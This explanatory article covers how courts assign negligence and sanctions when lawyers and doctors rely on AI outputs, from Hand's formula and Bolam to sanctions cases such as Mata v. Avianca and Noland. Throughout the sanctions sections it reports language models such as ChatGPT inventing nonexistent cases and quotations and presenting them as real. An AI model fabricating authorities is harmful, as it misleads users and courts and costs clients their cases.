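# How courts assign negligence when professionals rely on opaque AI recommendations

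## How negligence law judges a professional who relies on a machine

Negligence is the branch of civil law that requires people to pay for harm they carelessly cause. A negligence claim by a client or patient against a lawyer, doctor or other professional is called a malpractice claim, though English lawyers usually call it professional or clinical negligence. Professionals have always relied on things they did not produce, such as textbooks, laboratory results and the work of juniors, and they now also rely on artificial intelligence. A language model may draft a legal argument and supply the cases to support it. Hospital software may estimate a patient's risk of sepsis or mark a suspicious shadow on a scan.

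When one of these outputs is wrong, nobody can sue the software itself, so a court looks at the people and companies around it, often starting with the professional who acted on the output. The court asks whether that professional was careless to rely on it without doing more. Judges have answered this question many times for lawyers, mostly when punishing false court filings, but rarely for clinicians. Where they have not answered it, one has to reason from rules that courts developed before the technology existed.

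### What a claimant must prove

A negligence claim has four parts: duty, breach, causation and loss. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it by falling below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution that courts expect of a reasonably competent member of the profession. The breach must have caused harm of a kind for which courts award damages. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *New statement on liability for AI harms*, expects English courts to apply these requirements to many AI cases without difficulty.

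A professional's duty to their own client or patient is seldom in dispute. Hall explains in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that a doctor takes on professional duties by beginning to care for a patient. American courts have sometimes found that a doctor already owed these duties to a patient who had only made an appointment. Consulting software does not end the professional relationship.

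Causation is harder to prove. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, an English case that reached the House of Lords in 1997, a child in hospital suffered a cardiac arrest and brain damage after no doctor answered a night sister's call. According to the Law Gazette, both sides agreed that the failure to come was negligent and that intubating the child would have prevented the injury. The claim still failed because the family could not prove that the doctor would probably have intubated if she had come. By the same reasoning, a lawyer or doctor who carelessly fails to check an AI output may escape liability if the check would not have exposed the error.

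A professional who breaches a duty is not liable for every loss that follows. *The evolving standard*, by the Hogan Lovells lawyers Vandercruyssen and Drawbell, points out that the loss must also fall within the scope of the duty the professional took on.

### How courts decide what a competent professional would have done

Most arguments about AI will be about breach. Jurors and judges do not know how an oncologist sets a dose, so in a typical American malpractice trial each side calls expert witnesses to describe what competent practitioners do. Courts have traditionally used custom to decide whether there was a breach. In the older case law quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025), courts measured doctors against the "customary and proper methods of diagnosis or treatment" in their branch of medicine.

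The law's reliance on customary medical practice is loosening. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Its restatements carry weight with courts but do not bind them. This one defines reasonable care as the skill and knowledge regarded as competent among similar clinicians in comparable circumstances. According to an abstract reproduced in the American Law Institute's *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), juries may in some cases override a customary practice that falls short of contemporary standards. States can choose whether to adopt the new standard, and according to the same abstract, many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

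English law reached a similar position by a different route. *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) concerned a patient who suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, at a time when doctors disagreed about whether to give relaxant drugs first. Under the resulting Bolam test, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of peers would have acted the same way, even if another body would have acted differently, so the judge does not choose between two respectable schools of practice.

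In *Bolitho*, the Lords limited this by holding that a judge may reject the defence experts' opinion if it does not withstand logical analysis. In a medical case, the experts must also be shown to have weighed the risks against the benefits. The bar for rejection is high. The defence expert in *Bolitho* thought the child's symptoms did not suggest a progressive respiratory collapse, and that a small risk of total failure did not justify an invasive procedure. According to Timms Law's *Bolitho Test*, Lord Browne-Wilkinson could not call that view illogical. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued its final statement on AI harms. The first takeaway for clinical cases in Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) is that Bolam still applies.

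There may be no settled custom for using a new tool. If most doctors in a department accept a program's alerts without looking further, a defendant in a custom-based American court could offer that habit as the standard. An English judge applying *Bolitho* would want a reason for the habit, and an American jury under the new restatement might too. Doctors who accept the alerts because they have read a good validation study have a reason to give, but those who accept them only because the ward is busy would find it harder to offer one.

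### The price of a precaution

Judges sometimes need a way to decide whether a precaution was worth taking. The best-known one comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a pier. The row broke loose, and one barge, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier and had not returned.

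Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty to guard against such accidents depends on three quantities: the probability of the accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

For an AI output, B is the burden of checking it, such as the minutes spent opening a legal database or the price and discomfort of a second test. P is the chance that the output is wrong and someone is harmed as a result, and L is the size of that harm. In an invented example, looking up a case costs a lawyer $30 of time, one in fifty AI-supplied citations is false, and a false one costs the client $5,000. P × L is then $100, which is more than the $30 burden, so the lawyer should have checked. Courts rarely do this arithmetic in professional cases, and nobody knows P precisely for most tools.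 The formula still helps explain why skipping an easy check on a risky output is so hard to excuse.

The formula also needs refining because many checks catch only some errors. If a check would catch a share *r* of them, its benefit is *r* × P × L. Rereading a risk score on the screen takes a doctor almost no effort, but it catches almost no errors, so *r* is close to zero. Rereading is therefore not a precaution, however serious the danger, and the court has to consider other measures, such as examining the patient again or not using the program.

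Hand applied the same point to the barge. He reasoned that the tug's men would have ignored any protest the attendant made about the lines, so the attendant's absence did not cause the barges to break away. But if the attendant had been aboard, he would have found the leak, and two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep the barge afloat. The owner therefore recovered in full for the collision damage but had to bear a third of the sinking damage.

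### Malpractice, sanctions and discipline

A professional who relies on a bad output may face very different kinds of proceedings, and much of the confusion about AI and negligence comes from mistaking a penalty in one for a finding in another.

| | Who complains | What must be proved | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice claim | The client or patient | Duty, breach, causation and loss, as more likely than not | Damages paid to the claimant |
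| Court sanction | The opposing party, or the judge unprompted | Misconduct in the case before the court, such as filing a document without reasonable inquiry; sometimes bad faith | A fine, payment of the other side's costs, or loss of the filing |
| Professional discipline | A licensing body or regulator, often after a client or judge reports the matter | Violation of the profession's rules, in most American states by clear and convincing evidence when the defendant is a lawyer | A reprimand, conditions on practice, suspension or loss of the licence |

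Unlike a court fine, a malpractice claim requires that the lawyer's mistake harmed the client. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a hopeless lawsuit may be fined but owe the client nothing, because the client would have lost even with real citations.

Sanctions rulings are nonetheless good evidence of the standard of care for lawyers. Many American ones rest on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry in the circumstances. A judge who applies that rule to a fabricated citation (a reference to a case, rule or quotation that does not exist) has to say what a reasonable lawyer would have checked. A malpractice court asks nearly the same question when it considers breach. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most states base their disciplinary codes,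 breaking a conduct rule does not by itself give the client a claim, but it may be evidence that the lawyer fell below the standard of care.

Sanctions rulings are incomplete evidence of how courts would judge negligence. In a sanctions hearing, the judge is protecting the court, usually hears no expert evidence on what other lawyers do, and does not need proof that the mistake caused a loss. Where a sanction requires bad faith, a lawyer who was merely careless may go unpunished, so a refusal to impose one does not mean that the lawyer took proper care.

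### Outputs that a professional can check and outputs that resist checking

A recommendation is opaque when the user cannot inspect or reconstruct how the system got from input to answer. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine*, a policy article in the *Milbank Quarterly*, describes a range of opacity. The least opaque systems use a fixed formula with a few variables of known weight, much like the scoring charts that doctors already fill in by hand. A doctor can recompute such a score and see which entry affected it most. The most opaque are "black-box" systems that keep learning from new data and generally cannot give the precise reasons for a recommendation.

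A user may be able to check an AI output without understanding how the machine produced it. Nobody can follow the computation by which a large language model produced a particular citation, but a lawyer can check whether the case is in the law reports and, if it is, read whether it supports the argument. The duty to verify is the obligation to check an AI output against an authoritative source before relying on it. What the duty requires is clear here because such a source exists.

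A risk score often has no such source. If a program gives a patient a 10 per cent chance of sepsis, the clinician cannot look up the true figure. Even the outcome says little about whether the score was right, since one in ten patients with an accurate score of 10 per cent will develop sepsis. The clinician can confirm that the program received the right blood pressure and can form their own view at the bedside. But if the program is valuable because it picks up patterns that clinicians miss, the clinician cannot tell from a disagreement which of them is mistaken. The *Milbank Quarterly* article concludes that the people who would be liable for a black-box system's mistakes may have had no way to avoid them in the individual case.

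Some checks don't require understanding how a tool reaches its recommendations. The same article describes a hypothetical algorithm for treating high blood pressure that its makers trained mostly on young, healthy people. A hospital then uses it on elderly patients, for whom guidelines suggest different thresholds. Anyone who compared the training population with the hospital's patients could see the problem. The article assigns responsibility for that check to the health system that bought the tool. How much of this checking an individual doctor must also do is unsettled. *Liability for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2024) leaves open whether doctors who cannot follow a system's reasoning must at least look into how it was developed and validated.

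### Following or rejecting the advice

A professional can follow or reject a recommendation, and the recommendation can be right or wrong, which makes four situations. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, examined these situations for doctors and split each one according to whether the AI recommended the ordinary treatment or a departure from it. Their example was the dose of bevacizumab, a chemotherapy drug, for a patient with ovarian cancer. They assumed that ordinary care was 15 milligrams per kilogram every three weeks.

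| What the doctor did | If the AI had recommended ordinary care | If the AI had recommended a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it, and it was right | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| Followed it, and it was wrong | Injury, probably no liability | Injury, probable liability |
| Rejected it, and it was right | Injury, probable liability | Injury, probably no liability |
| Rejected it, and it was wrong | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |

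In every scenario where the patient is injured, liability depends on whether the patient got the ordinary treatment, regardless of what the AI recommended. A doctor who gives the usual dose is probably not liable, even if the program correctly recommended a different one. Giving an unusual dose risks liability even when the program recommended it.

To limit liability, therefore, the "safest" way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes", as Ridley quotes from the article in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. Price and his co-authors did not welcome this. An AI that performs better than doctors will sometimes disagree with them, and a doctor who follows it only when it agrees gains nothing from it in those cases.

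They also expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence for departing from ordinary care well before holding doctors liable for rejecting AI advice, according to a passage in HealthExec. One reason, given in their 2024 chapter, is that American courts protect a doctor who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession. Once enough competent doctors follow a program's advice, that doctrine protects others who do the same, and it still protects those who keep to the old practice. Liability for failing to use AI at all raises separate questions.

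The argument is convincing as a reading of custom-based malpractice law, but in 2019 there were essentially no AI cases to test it on. It assumes that the doctor can identify the ordinary treatment without the machine, which is a fair assumption about a drug dose. A radiologist, however, can't look up what a scan contains in a table. Ordinary care in radiology means looking as carefully as a competent colleague would, and a mark the machine has put on the image may already have changed where the radiologist looks. The argument is also weaker wherever juries may find customary care inadequate. It is of little use for a lawyer with a list of AI-supplied cases, who has no customary answer to fall back on and has to look them up.

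### Blaming the computer

Companies blamed computers for their mistakes long before machine learning, and courts were not persuaded. Chandler (1977) collected several American examples in *Computer Transactions*. In the most quoted, *Ford Motor Credit Co. v. Swarens* (1969), Kentucky's highest court upheld punitive damages against a car-finance company. "Trust in the infallibility of a computer is hardly a defense," the court wrote, when the company had had plain and repeated opportunities to avoid the error.

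The same lender had already lost a Georgia case, *Ford Motor Credit Co. v. Hitchcock* (1967), which Chandler describes in more detail. The lender's computer listed a customer's car payments as overdue, apparently because the accounting department had never entered them. The agent who came to repossess the car saw two money-order receipts and a copy of a cashier's check that showed the account was current. He reported this to his superiors, who told him to take the car anyway. The appeals court upheld the jury's award of exemplary damages.

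In the Tenth Circuit case *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer blamed its computer for reinstating a lapsed policy. The policyholder had killed a pedestrian while driving, then mailed his premium later the same morning and told the local agent about the accident. The computer, which had no data about the accident, reinstated the policy from a minute past midnight, before the crash. State Farm argued that the machine was "unimaginative" and that the company had never knowingly given up its right to refuse cover. The court answered that several employees knew the facts before the reinstatement notice went out, and that the company was responsible for the errors of the people who supplied the computer's information.

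None of these was a malpractice case. *Bockhorst* was decided on waiver, a doctrine of insurance and contract law, and the Ford awards punished conduct worse than carelessness. The computer's owner also sometimes won. In *Port City State Bank v. American National Bank* (1973), which Chandler also discusses, a bank missed a deadline for returning two checks because its new computer had broken down. The court excused the delay, partly because the bank had worked diligently to process the checks by other means and repair the machine. Across these cases, the owners' response to the fault mattered more than the involvement of a computer. British judges now take a similar approach to AI. In *Elden v HMRC* (2026), a tax case that Vandercruyssen and Drawbell cite, the tribunal held the human who relies on the tool responsible for accuracy.

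The old cases are strongest as precedents when the new facts resemble theirs. Ford's staff could have checked the ledger against a receipt, much as a lawyer can check a citation against the law reports. The old cases are less useful for judging a doctor who had nothing to check the score against.

### Telling oversight from sign-off

Most organisations that use AI for serious decisions can point to a person who approved the result. That approval may be meaningful oversight, which is review by someone able to find and correct the machine's error, or a ritual sign-off, which satisfies a formal requirement but could not, or did not, detect anything. In *Palmer v. Columbia Gas of Ohio*, another of Chandler's cases, a federal appeals court held that customers facing automatic disconnection by a computerised billing system were entitled at least to human intervention. A clerk who confirmed each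 disconnection without opening the account would have intervened in name only.

No court has adopted a single test for the difference, but the facts that matter are fairly clear. Reviewers need enough time to look at the case and enough skill to recognise an error in it. They also need information beyond the machine's own answer, and that information has to reach them. At State Farm, the claims staff knew about the accident while another division's computer was reinstating the policy. Finally, reviewers need the authority to change the result. Ford's repossession agent had the receipts but no power to leave the car where it was.

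A reviewer with all of these may still miss the error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and overlook evidence against it. Experimenters have measured this bias. In a lawsuit, most of the proof will come from records. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell expect disputes to depend on why the professional chose the tool, whether it suited the task and how anyone checked its outputs.

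The court must still decide whether a proper check could have found the particular error. Such a check can almost always find a fabricated citation, so a lawyer who signed without looking has little left to argue about breach. But it may not be able to find an error in an opaque score. In that case the missing check did not cause the harm, just as the bargee's absence did not cause the *Anna C* to break loose. To succeed, a patient will have to show that someone was careless earlier, in choosing the program or in using it on patients it did not fit.

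## Lawyers who filed invented citations in American courts

Most American court decisions about professionals who rely on AI involve lawyers who asked a language model for cases that support an argument and filed the answer without looking the cases up. Nearly all of these rulings are sanctions, not malpractice judgments, and since 2023 they have become stricter about what a lawyer must check before signing a filing.

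### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs claims from international flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practised for about thirty years but only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a kind of search engine.

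Schwartz told ChatGPT to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT supplied summaries of decisions that did not exist. He cited these decisions in a brief, which his colleague Peter LoDuca signed without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them.

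The judge ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, and they handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision, and he had looked for *Varghese* without finding it. He did not admit using ChatGPT until late May 2023, after the judge had threatened sanctions.

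In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge Castel (2023) readily found a breach of Rule 11's duty of reasonable inquiry, since a fake opinion is not existing law. The lawyers' state of mind was harder to judge. When an opponent asks for Rule 11 sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the filing, and after that an objectively unreasonable inquiry is enough for a penalty. Because Castel raised the issue himself, the lawyers had no such grace period, so binding precedent required subjective bad faith. Sloppy research would not have met that test. He found bad faith because Schwartz had good reason to think the cases were fake and avoided confirming it, and because LoDuca made no inquiry at all.

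The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 between them. They also had to send the ruling to Mata and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it. *Mata* is therefore weaker evidence about carelessness than its fame suggests, because much of the conduct Castel punished happened after the brief was filed.

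### A duty to read every case

In September 2025, the California Court of Appeal issued the state's first published opinion on invented citations, *Noland v. Land of the Free*. Sylvia Noland was appealing after losing her lawsuit without a trial. According to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, used ChatGPT to improve his brief and then ran it through three other AI systems, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The brief he filed still contained 21 fake quotations.

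Mostafavi's check was a poor one. A language model can produce plausible text about a case without consulting it, so a second model may fail to flag what the first one invented. In Hand formula terms, the share of errors that such a check would catch (*r*) was low, while a legal database would have exposed nearly all of them.

The court held that relying on nonexistent authorities breaches a lawyer's duties of candour and competence. It also held that doing so makes an appeal frivolous under rule 8.204(a)(1)(B) of the California Rules of Court, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion* (2025). Mostafavi said he had not known that AI could invent authorities. The judges rejected that excuse because lawyers have a basic duty to read what they cite, according to a case summary by the Texas prosecutors' association, TDCAA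 (2025). The California Court of Appeal wrote that no court filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified". Mostafavi had to pay the court $10,000 and give his client a copy of the opinion, and the clerk sent another to the State Bar.

In *Shayan v. Shakib*, decided in December 2025, the lawyer denied that AI had produced the false quotations in his brief and called them "clerical citation errors", according to the California Court of Appeal (2025). He still had to pay $7,500. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) quotes the panel's explanation that the lawyer who signs a brief answers for its contents whether or not AI was involved. Courts that reason this way don't need to examine how the program worked, so its opacity is no defence for the lawyer.

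In July 2026 another California appeals court, the First District, ordered Carlton Floyd, a lawyer in Eureka, to pay $1,500 for a brief with fabricated quotations and other false citations. Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026) reports that the court held that lawyers have a nondelegable duty to verify every authority personally before submitting it. A paralegal's check is therefore not enough, as the title of Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) indicates.

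The First District's rule goes beyond the usual non-delegable duty, which lets someone else do the work but leaves the holder liable if it goes wrong. Under this rule the lawyer must check the citations personally, and an honest belief that a colleague had checked them would be no defense. Negligence law doesn't clearly require personal checking. A trained paralegal with a database can find a fake case as reliably as a partner can, and for less money, so a malpractice court could decide that a firm with a good paralegal check had met the standard of care. The firm would still normally be liable if the paralegal did the check carelessly.

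In June 2026 California's First District Court of Appeal affirmed $6,000 in sanctions against lawyers in a wage dispute. The sanctions were imposed under section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, California's counterpart to Rule 11, according to Proskauer's *Quinteros v. Harbor Distrib., LLC* (2026). In September the state Supreme Court refused to review the decision or remove its status as a published precedent, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Calif. Supreme Court Lets Stand Attorney Sanctions for AI Hallucinations* (2026).

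### How careless a lawyer has to be

Federal appeals courts have reached similar results through Rule 38 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which lets them award damages and costs for a frivolous appeal. An appeal can be frivolous because it was hopeless from the start or because of how the lawyer argued it. Citing invented cases makes an appeal frivolous in the second way, even if an honest brief might have succeeded.

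Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer, represented herself in a suit against Frontier Airlines after its agents left her off an overbooked flight. Her appeal brief cited seven cases that ChatGPT had invented and attributed false quotations or propositions to two real ones. In the account quoted by Colorado Politics (2026), she made an argument, asked for a Tenth Circuit case to support it, and received a plausible case name with made-up reasoning.

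In *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines, Inc* (2026), the Tenth Circuit asked whether the conduct of Amarsingh's lawyer, viewed objectively, showed intentional or reckless disregard of a lawyer's duties to the court, not whether she had meant to deceive the judges. They found her conduct reckless because she had completely failed to confirm that the cases existed, supported her points and contained the words she quoted. She had to pay Frontier $1,000, and the court reported her to Maryland's disciplinary authority. It kept the payment low because she had been candid and because lawyers' use of AI was still new when she filed in January 2025. Later offenders are unlikely to receive the same allowance for novelty. The ruling is not binding precedent, though other courts may cite it.

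Recklessness is ordinarily worse than negligence, so a malpractice court that accepted this reasoning would easily find a breach where a lawyer had checked nothing. The case would be harder if the lawyer had looked up eighteen of twenty citations before running out of time, because the Tenth Circuit relied on a complete failure to check, and Castel had also treated an inadequate inquiry as less serious than none. Under *Noland*, however, a lawyer who files even one unread citation breaks the rule.

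The Sixth Circuit was much harsher a month later. Van Irion and Russ Egli represented a man who had sued the city of Athens, Tennessee, over events at a fireworks show in 2022. Their briefs in three appeals contained over two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. The court ordered them to provide copies of the authorities they cited, disclose any use of AI and explain how they had checked the citations. They refused, calling the order void because the clerk had signed it. The court therefore never learned whether AI had produced the citations, but it did not need that information to reach its decision.

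In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.*, Judge Bush (2026) explained that even an inadvertently frivolous appeal can bring sanctions under Rule 38, but the rule covers only costs and fees. The court relied on its inherent authority to add fines, and that authority requires bad faith. Bad faith means that the case was at least partly meritless, that the lawyers knew or should have known this, and that they had an improper motive. Bush found that the lawyers' motive was improper because they tried to force a result the law did not allow, and added that they had failed to explain themselves.

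Under that reasoning, nearly everyone who files an invented case acts in bad faith, because they all hope it will help them win. A candid first offender could fairly reply that "should have known" describes negligence rather than bad faith. Irion and Egli could not credibly make that argument, because both had been disciplined before for lack of candour to a court.

The court ordered each lawyer to pay $15,000, ordered them together to pay their opponents' full legal fees and double costs, and referred them to its chief judge for possible discipline. Reddick (2026) reports in *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* that the fees came to $26,315.09 and the opponents had no costs to claim. Her six-figure total assumes that each lawyer was fined $45,000, but according to the opinion, the $15,000 fine covers all three appeals, so the total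 is $56,315.09.

The state of mind that a court must find depends on which power it uses.

| Power | What the court must find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, raised by the judge (Second Circuit) | Subjective bad faith | *Mata* |
| Rule 11, after an opponent's motion and a 21-day chance to withdraw (Second Circuit) | An objectively unreasonable inquiry | Described in *Mata* |
| Rule 38, Tenth Circuit | Intentional or reckless disregard of duty, judged objectively | *Amarsingh* |
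| Rule 38, Sixth Circuit | A frivolous appeal, even an inadvertent one | *Whiting* |
| A federal court's inherent authority | Bad faith or conduct equivalent to it | *Mata* and *Whiting* |
| California appellate rules | Unread, false authorities; ignorance of AI's faults is no excuse | *Noland* |

The objective Rule 11 test, which applies after an opponent's motion, is the closest to negligence.

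### What an hour of checking is worth

Suppose a brief contains 20 citations from a language model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being invented, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is fake is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64 per cent. A spot check helps very little. If the lawyer looks up one citation and finds that it is real, the chance that at least one of the other 19 is fake is still 62 per cent.

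Suppose also that an hour of checking costs $300, that a court or opponent notices the fakes in half of the briefs that contain them, and that the penalty is $5,000. The expected penalty for skipping the check is 0.64 × 0.5 × $5,000, or about $1,600, which is more than five times the cost of checking. The lawyer would save money by skipping the check only if fakes were noticed in fewer than about 9 per cent of the briefs that contain them.

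The result depends on how thorough the check is. An hour allows three minutes for each of the twenty citations, enough to confirm that the case exists and search it for a quotation, but not to read the opinion. If reading all twenty properly took ten hours, it would cost $3,000, more than the expected penalty. If better software lowered the error rate to 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one fake would fall to about 9.5 per cent and the expected penalty to about $240, less than the $300 cost of even the one-hour check.

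This reasoning misuses the Hand formula, however, because L is the harm to other people, not the fine. Invented cases waste the opponent's and the court's time, and they can lose the client an argument. If a brief containing them does $20,000 of total damage, the better software still leaves an expected loss of about $1,900, which easily justifies the hour of checking. The duty in *Noland* does not depend on this arithmetic, since it applies to every citation however reliable the tool.

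Real errors are also not independent. In *Whiting*, Bush quoted an earlier court's observation that AI is more likely to invent a case when little or no real authority supports the lawyer's point. Fakes therefore tend to come in groups, as they did for Amarsingh and Mostafavi. At the same average error rate, fewer briefs are affected, but each contains more fakes.

### Checking the other side's citations

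Opposing lawyers alerted the courts to the fake citations in *Mata* and *Whiting*, but not in *Noland*. The *Noland* court found the appeal frivolous but refused to award the opposing lawyers legal fees, because they seemed to have learned of the fakes only from the court's own order. Other judges have since told lawyers that they should check what their opponents cite.

ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes several of these cases. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up the cases his opponent cited. The judge wrote that answering an argument includes a basic check of its citations, but did not sanction the lawyer, who had cited no fake cases himself.

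UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes the oral argument in *Landberg v. City of New York*, an appeal over a fall on a sidewalk. The judges asked the lawyers for both defendants why they had not reported the invented cases in the plaintiff's brief. The city's lawyer answered that she had concentrated on the part that concerned the city. The plaintiff's lawyer later had to pay $8,000 and his firm $2,500 (Loudon, 2026, *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*). He had broken the firm's policy, which required lawyers to review AI output personally.

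Lawyers who catch invented citations can recover the cost. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) cites *Williams v. Honl*, where an Oregon court ordered just over $8,000 in fees for lawyers who had exposed the errors and then responded to the court's inquiry. But in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a federal court in New York refused fees to a defendant whose reply had not mentioned the invented cases.

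The best argument for checking citations is that failing to do so may hurt the lawyer's own client. In a California dispute between former domestic partners over a pet dog, Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody and visits. His former partner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. Torres Campos's lawyer did not notice and copied them into a proposed order, which the trial court adopted. The appeal judges agreed that the trial court was wrong to rely on the cases, but refused to consider the point because his own lawyer had failed to object and had drafted the order. They also made his lawyer pay $5,000 for invented citations in her appeal briefs, more than in other cases because she had not been forthcoming, according to California Attorney's Fees' *Appeal Sanctions*.

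Others object that this puts the burden on the wrong person. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". A lawyer who signs a filing under Rule 11 vouches only for that filing. Lawyers must report serious misconduct that they know about, but as the UIC Law Library notes, they have no general duty to investigate every document an opponent files. Their clients would have to pay for that work, even if it found no errors.

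The objection is persuasive for minor citations but not for the cases on which an opponent's argument depends. A lawyer has to read those anyway to answer them, so discovering that one does not exist takes almost no extra work. A lawyer who copies an opponent's citation into a court order, as in the dog case, becomes responsible for it. The duty to check an opponent's work also does not excuse the lawyer who filed the fakes. Amarsingh complained that she had not received Frontier's corrected brief, which would have alerted her to the invented cases. The Tenth Circuit replied that Frontier had filed it electronically months earlier, and refused to excuse her on the ground that others should have spoken up sooner.

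### Case counts and deterrence

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a widely used public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. A reading list in the State Bar of California's 2026 *Panel 2 Written Materials* includes an essay titled "Nearly one thousand cases later". Barago wrote in June 2026 that a new report seemed to appear nearly every day, so the total has probably passed a thousand since. Such counts include cases where people represented themselves, but not fakes that went unnoticed.

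Bush took the steady stream of cases as proof that smaller fines had been "plainly inadequate". He may be right, but recorded cases could rise even if each lawyer had become more careful, because more lawyers now use AI and more judges and opponents look for its mistakes. Measuring deterrence would require knowing how many briefs lawyers prepare with AI and what share of those contain invented citations, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

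Penalties have not risen steadily. Mostafavi paid $10,000 in 2025, while Amarsingh and Floyd paid $1,000 and $1,500 in 2026. Much of the variation is explained by how lawyers behaved once they were caught. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that in August 2026 a Florida appeals court fined an unapologetic lawyer and referred him to the bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings.

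For many lawyers, the threat to their licence probably matters more than the fine. California judges must notify the State Bar of sanctions of $1,000 or more. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports that a Los Angeles judge ordered a State Farm lawyer to pay one cent less than that threshold after he or she filed several motions with fake cases and quotations. Another judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

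### Clients whose lawyers filed invented cases

These fines go to courts, opponents or public funds, not to the client. Some clients have lost a great deal. In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue*, a co-defendant's lawyer warned Affable's lawyer about numerous false citations, but Affable's lawyer did nothing. He then filed more AI-generated material and gave many answers in court, "only a few" of which were true, according to the judge. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on the merits of its defence.

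A court can also damage a client's case without ending it. In *Support Community v. MPH International*, which Barago also describes, a federal judge in California let the defendant refile its motion without the hallucinated cases but barred its lawyers from replacing them with new authorities or arguments.

Clients like these could sue their lawyers for malpractice, but reported claims are hard to find. Barago's article and the UIC Law Library's survey describe sanctions, fee awards and a default judgment, but neither mentions a malpractice suit by a client. Some clients may have sued without attracting attention or settled with the lawyer's insurer. The judges in *Mata* and *Noland* ordered the lawyers to send their clients the rulings, so those clients should know what happened.

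Breach would be easier to prove in such a claim than causation. The California Court of Appeal described Mostafavi's conduct as a violation of a basic duty he owed to his client as well as to the court. To prove causation, a client who lost a lawsuit must generally show that competent work would probably have produced a better result, which lawyers call proving the case within the case. The rule exists because damages are meant to put clients where competent work would have left them. In most states, a client whose original claim had only a one-in-three chance of success would recover nothing for losing it.

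Mata would face this problem if he sought damages for the fake citations. Above the Law reported that the court dismissed his claim against Avianca. To win damages, he would need real authority that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the treaty's two-year limit. ChatGPT invented cases on that point, and Castel noted that courts have generally read the treaty as seeking uniform time limits across countries. A claim that a lawyer had carelessly let the deadline pass would be separate and would not depend on the citations.

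Many other clients are probably in a similar position, since AI tends to invent cases where there is little real support. A case with little support is not always hopeless, though. In *Whiting*, Bush thought some legitimate case law might have supported the appeal, although the court rejected it.

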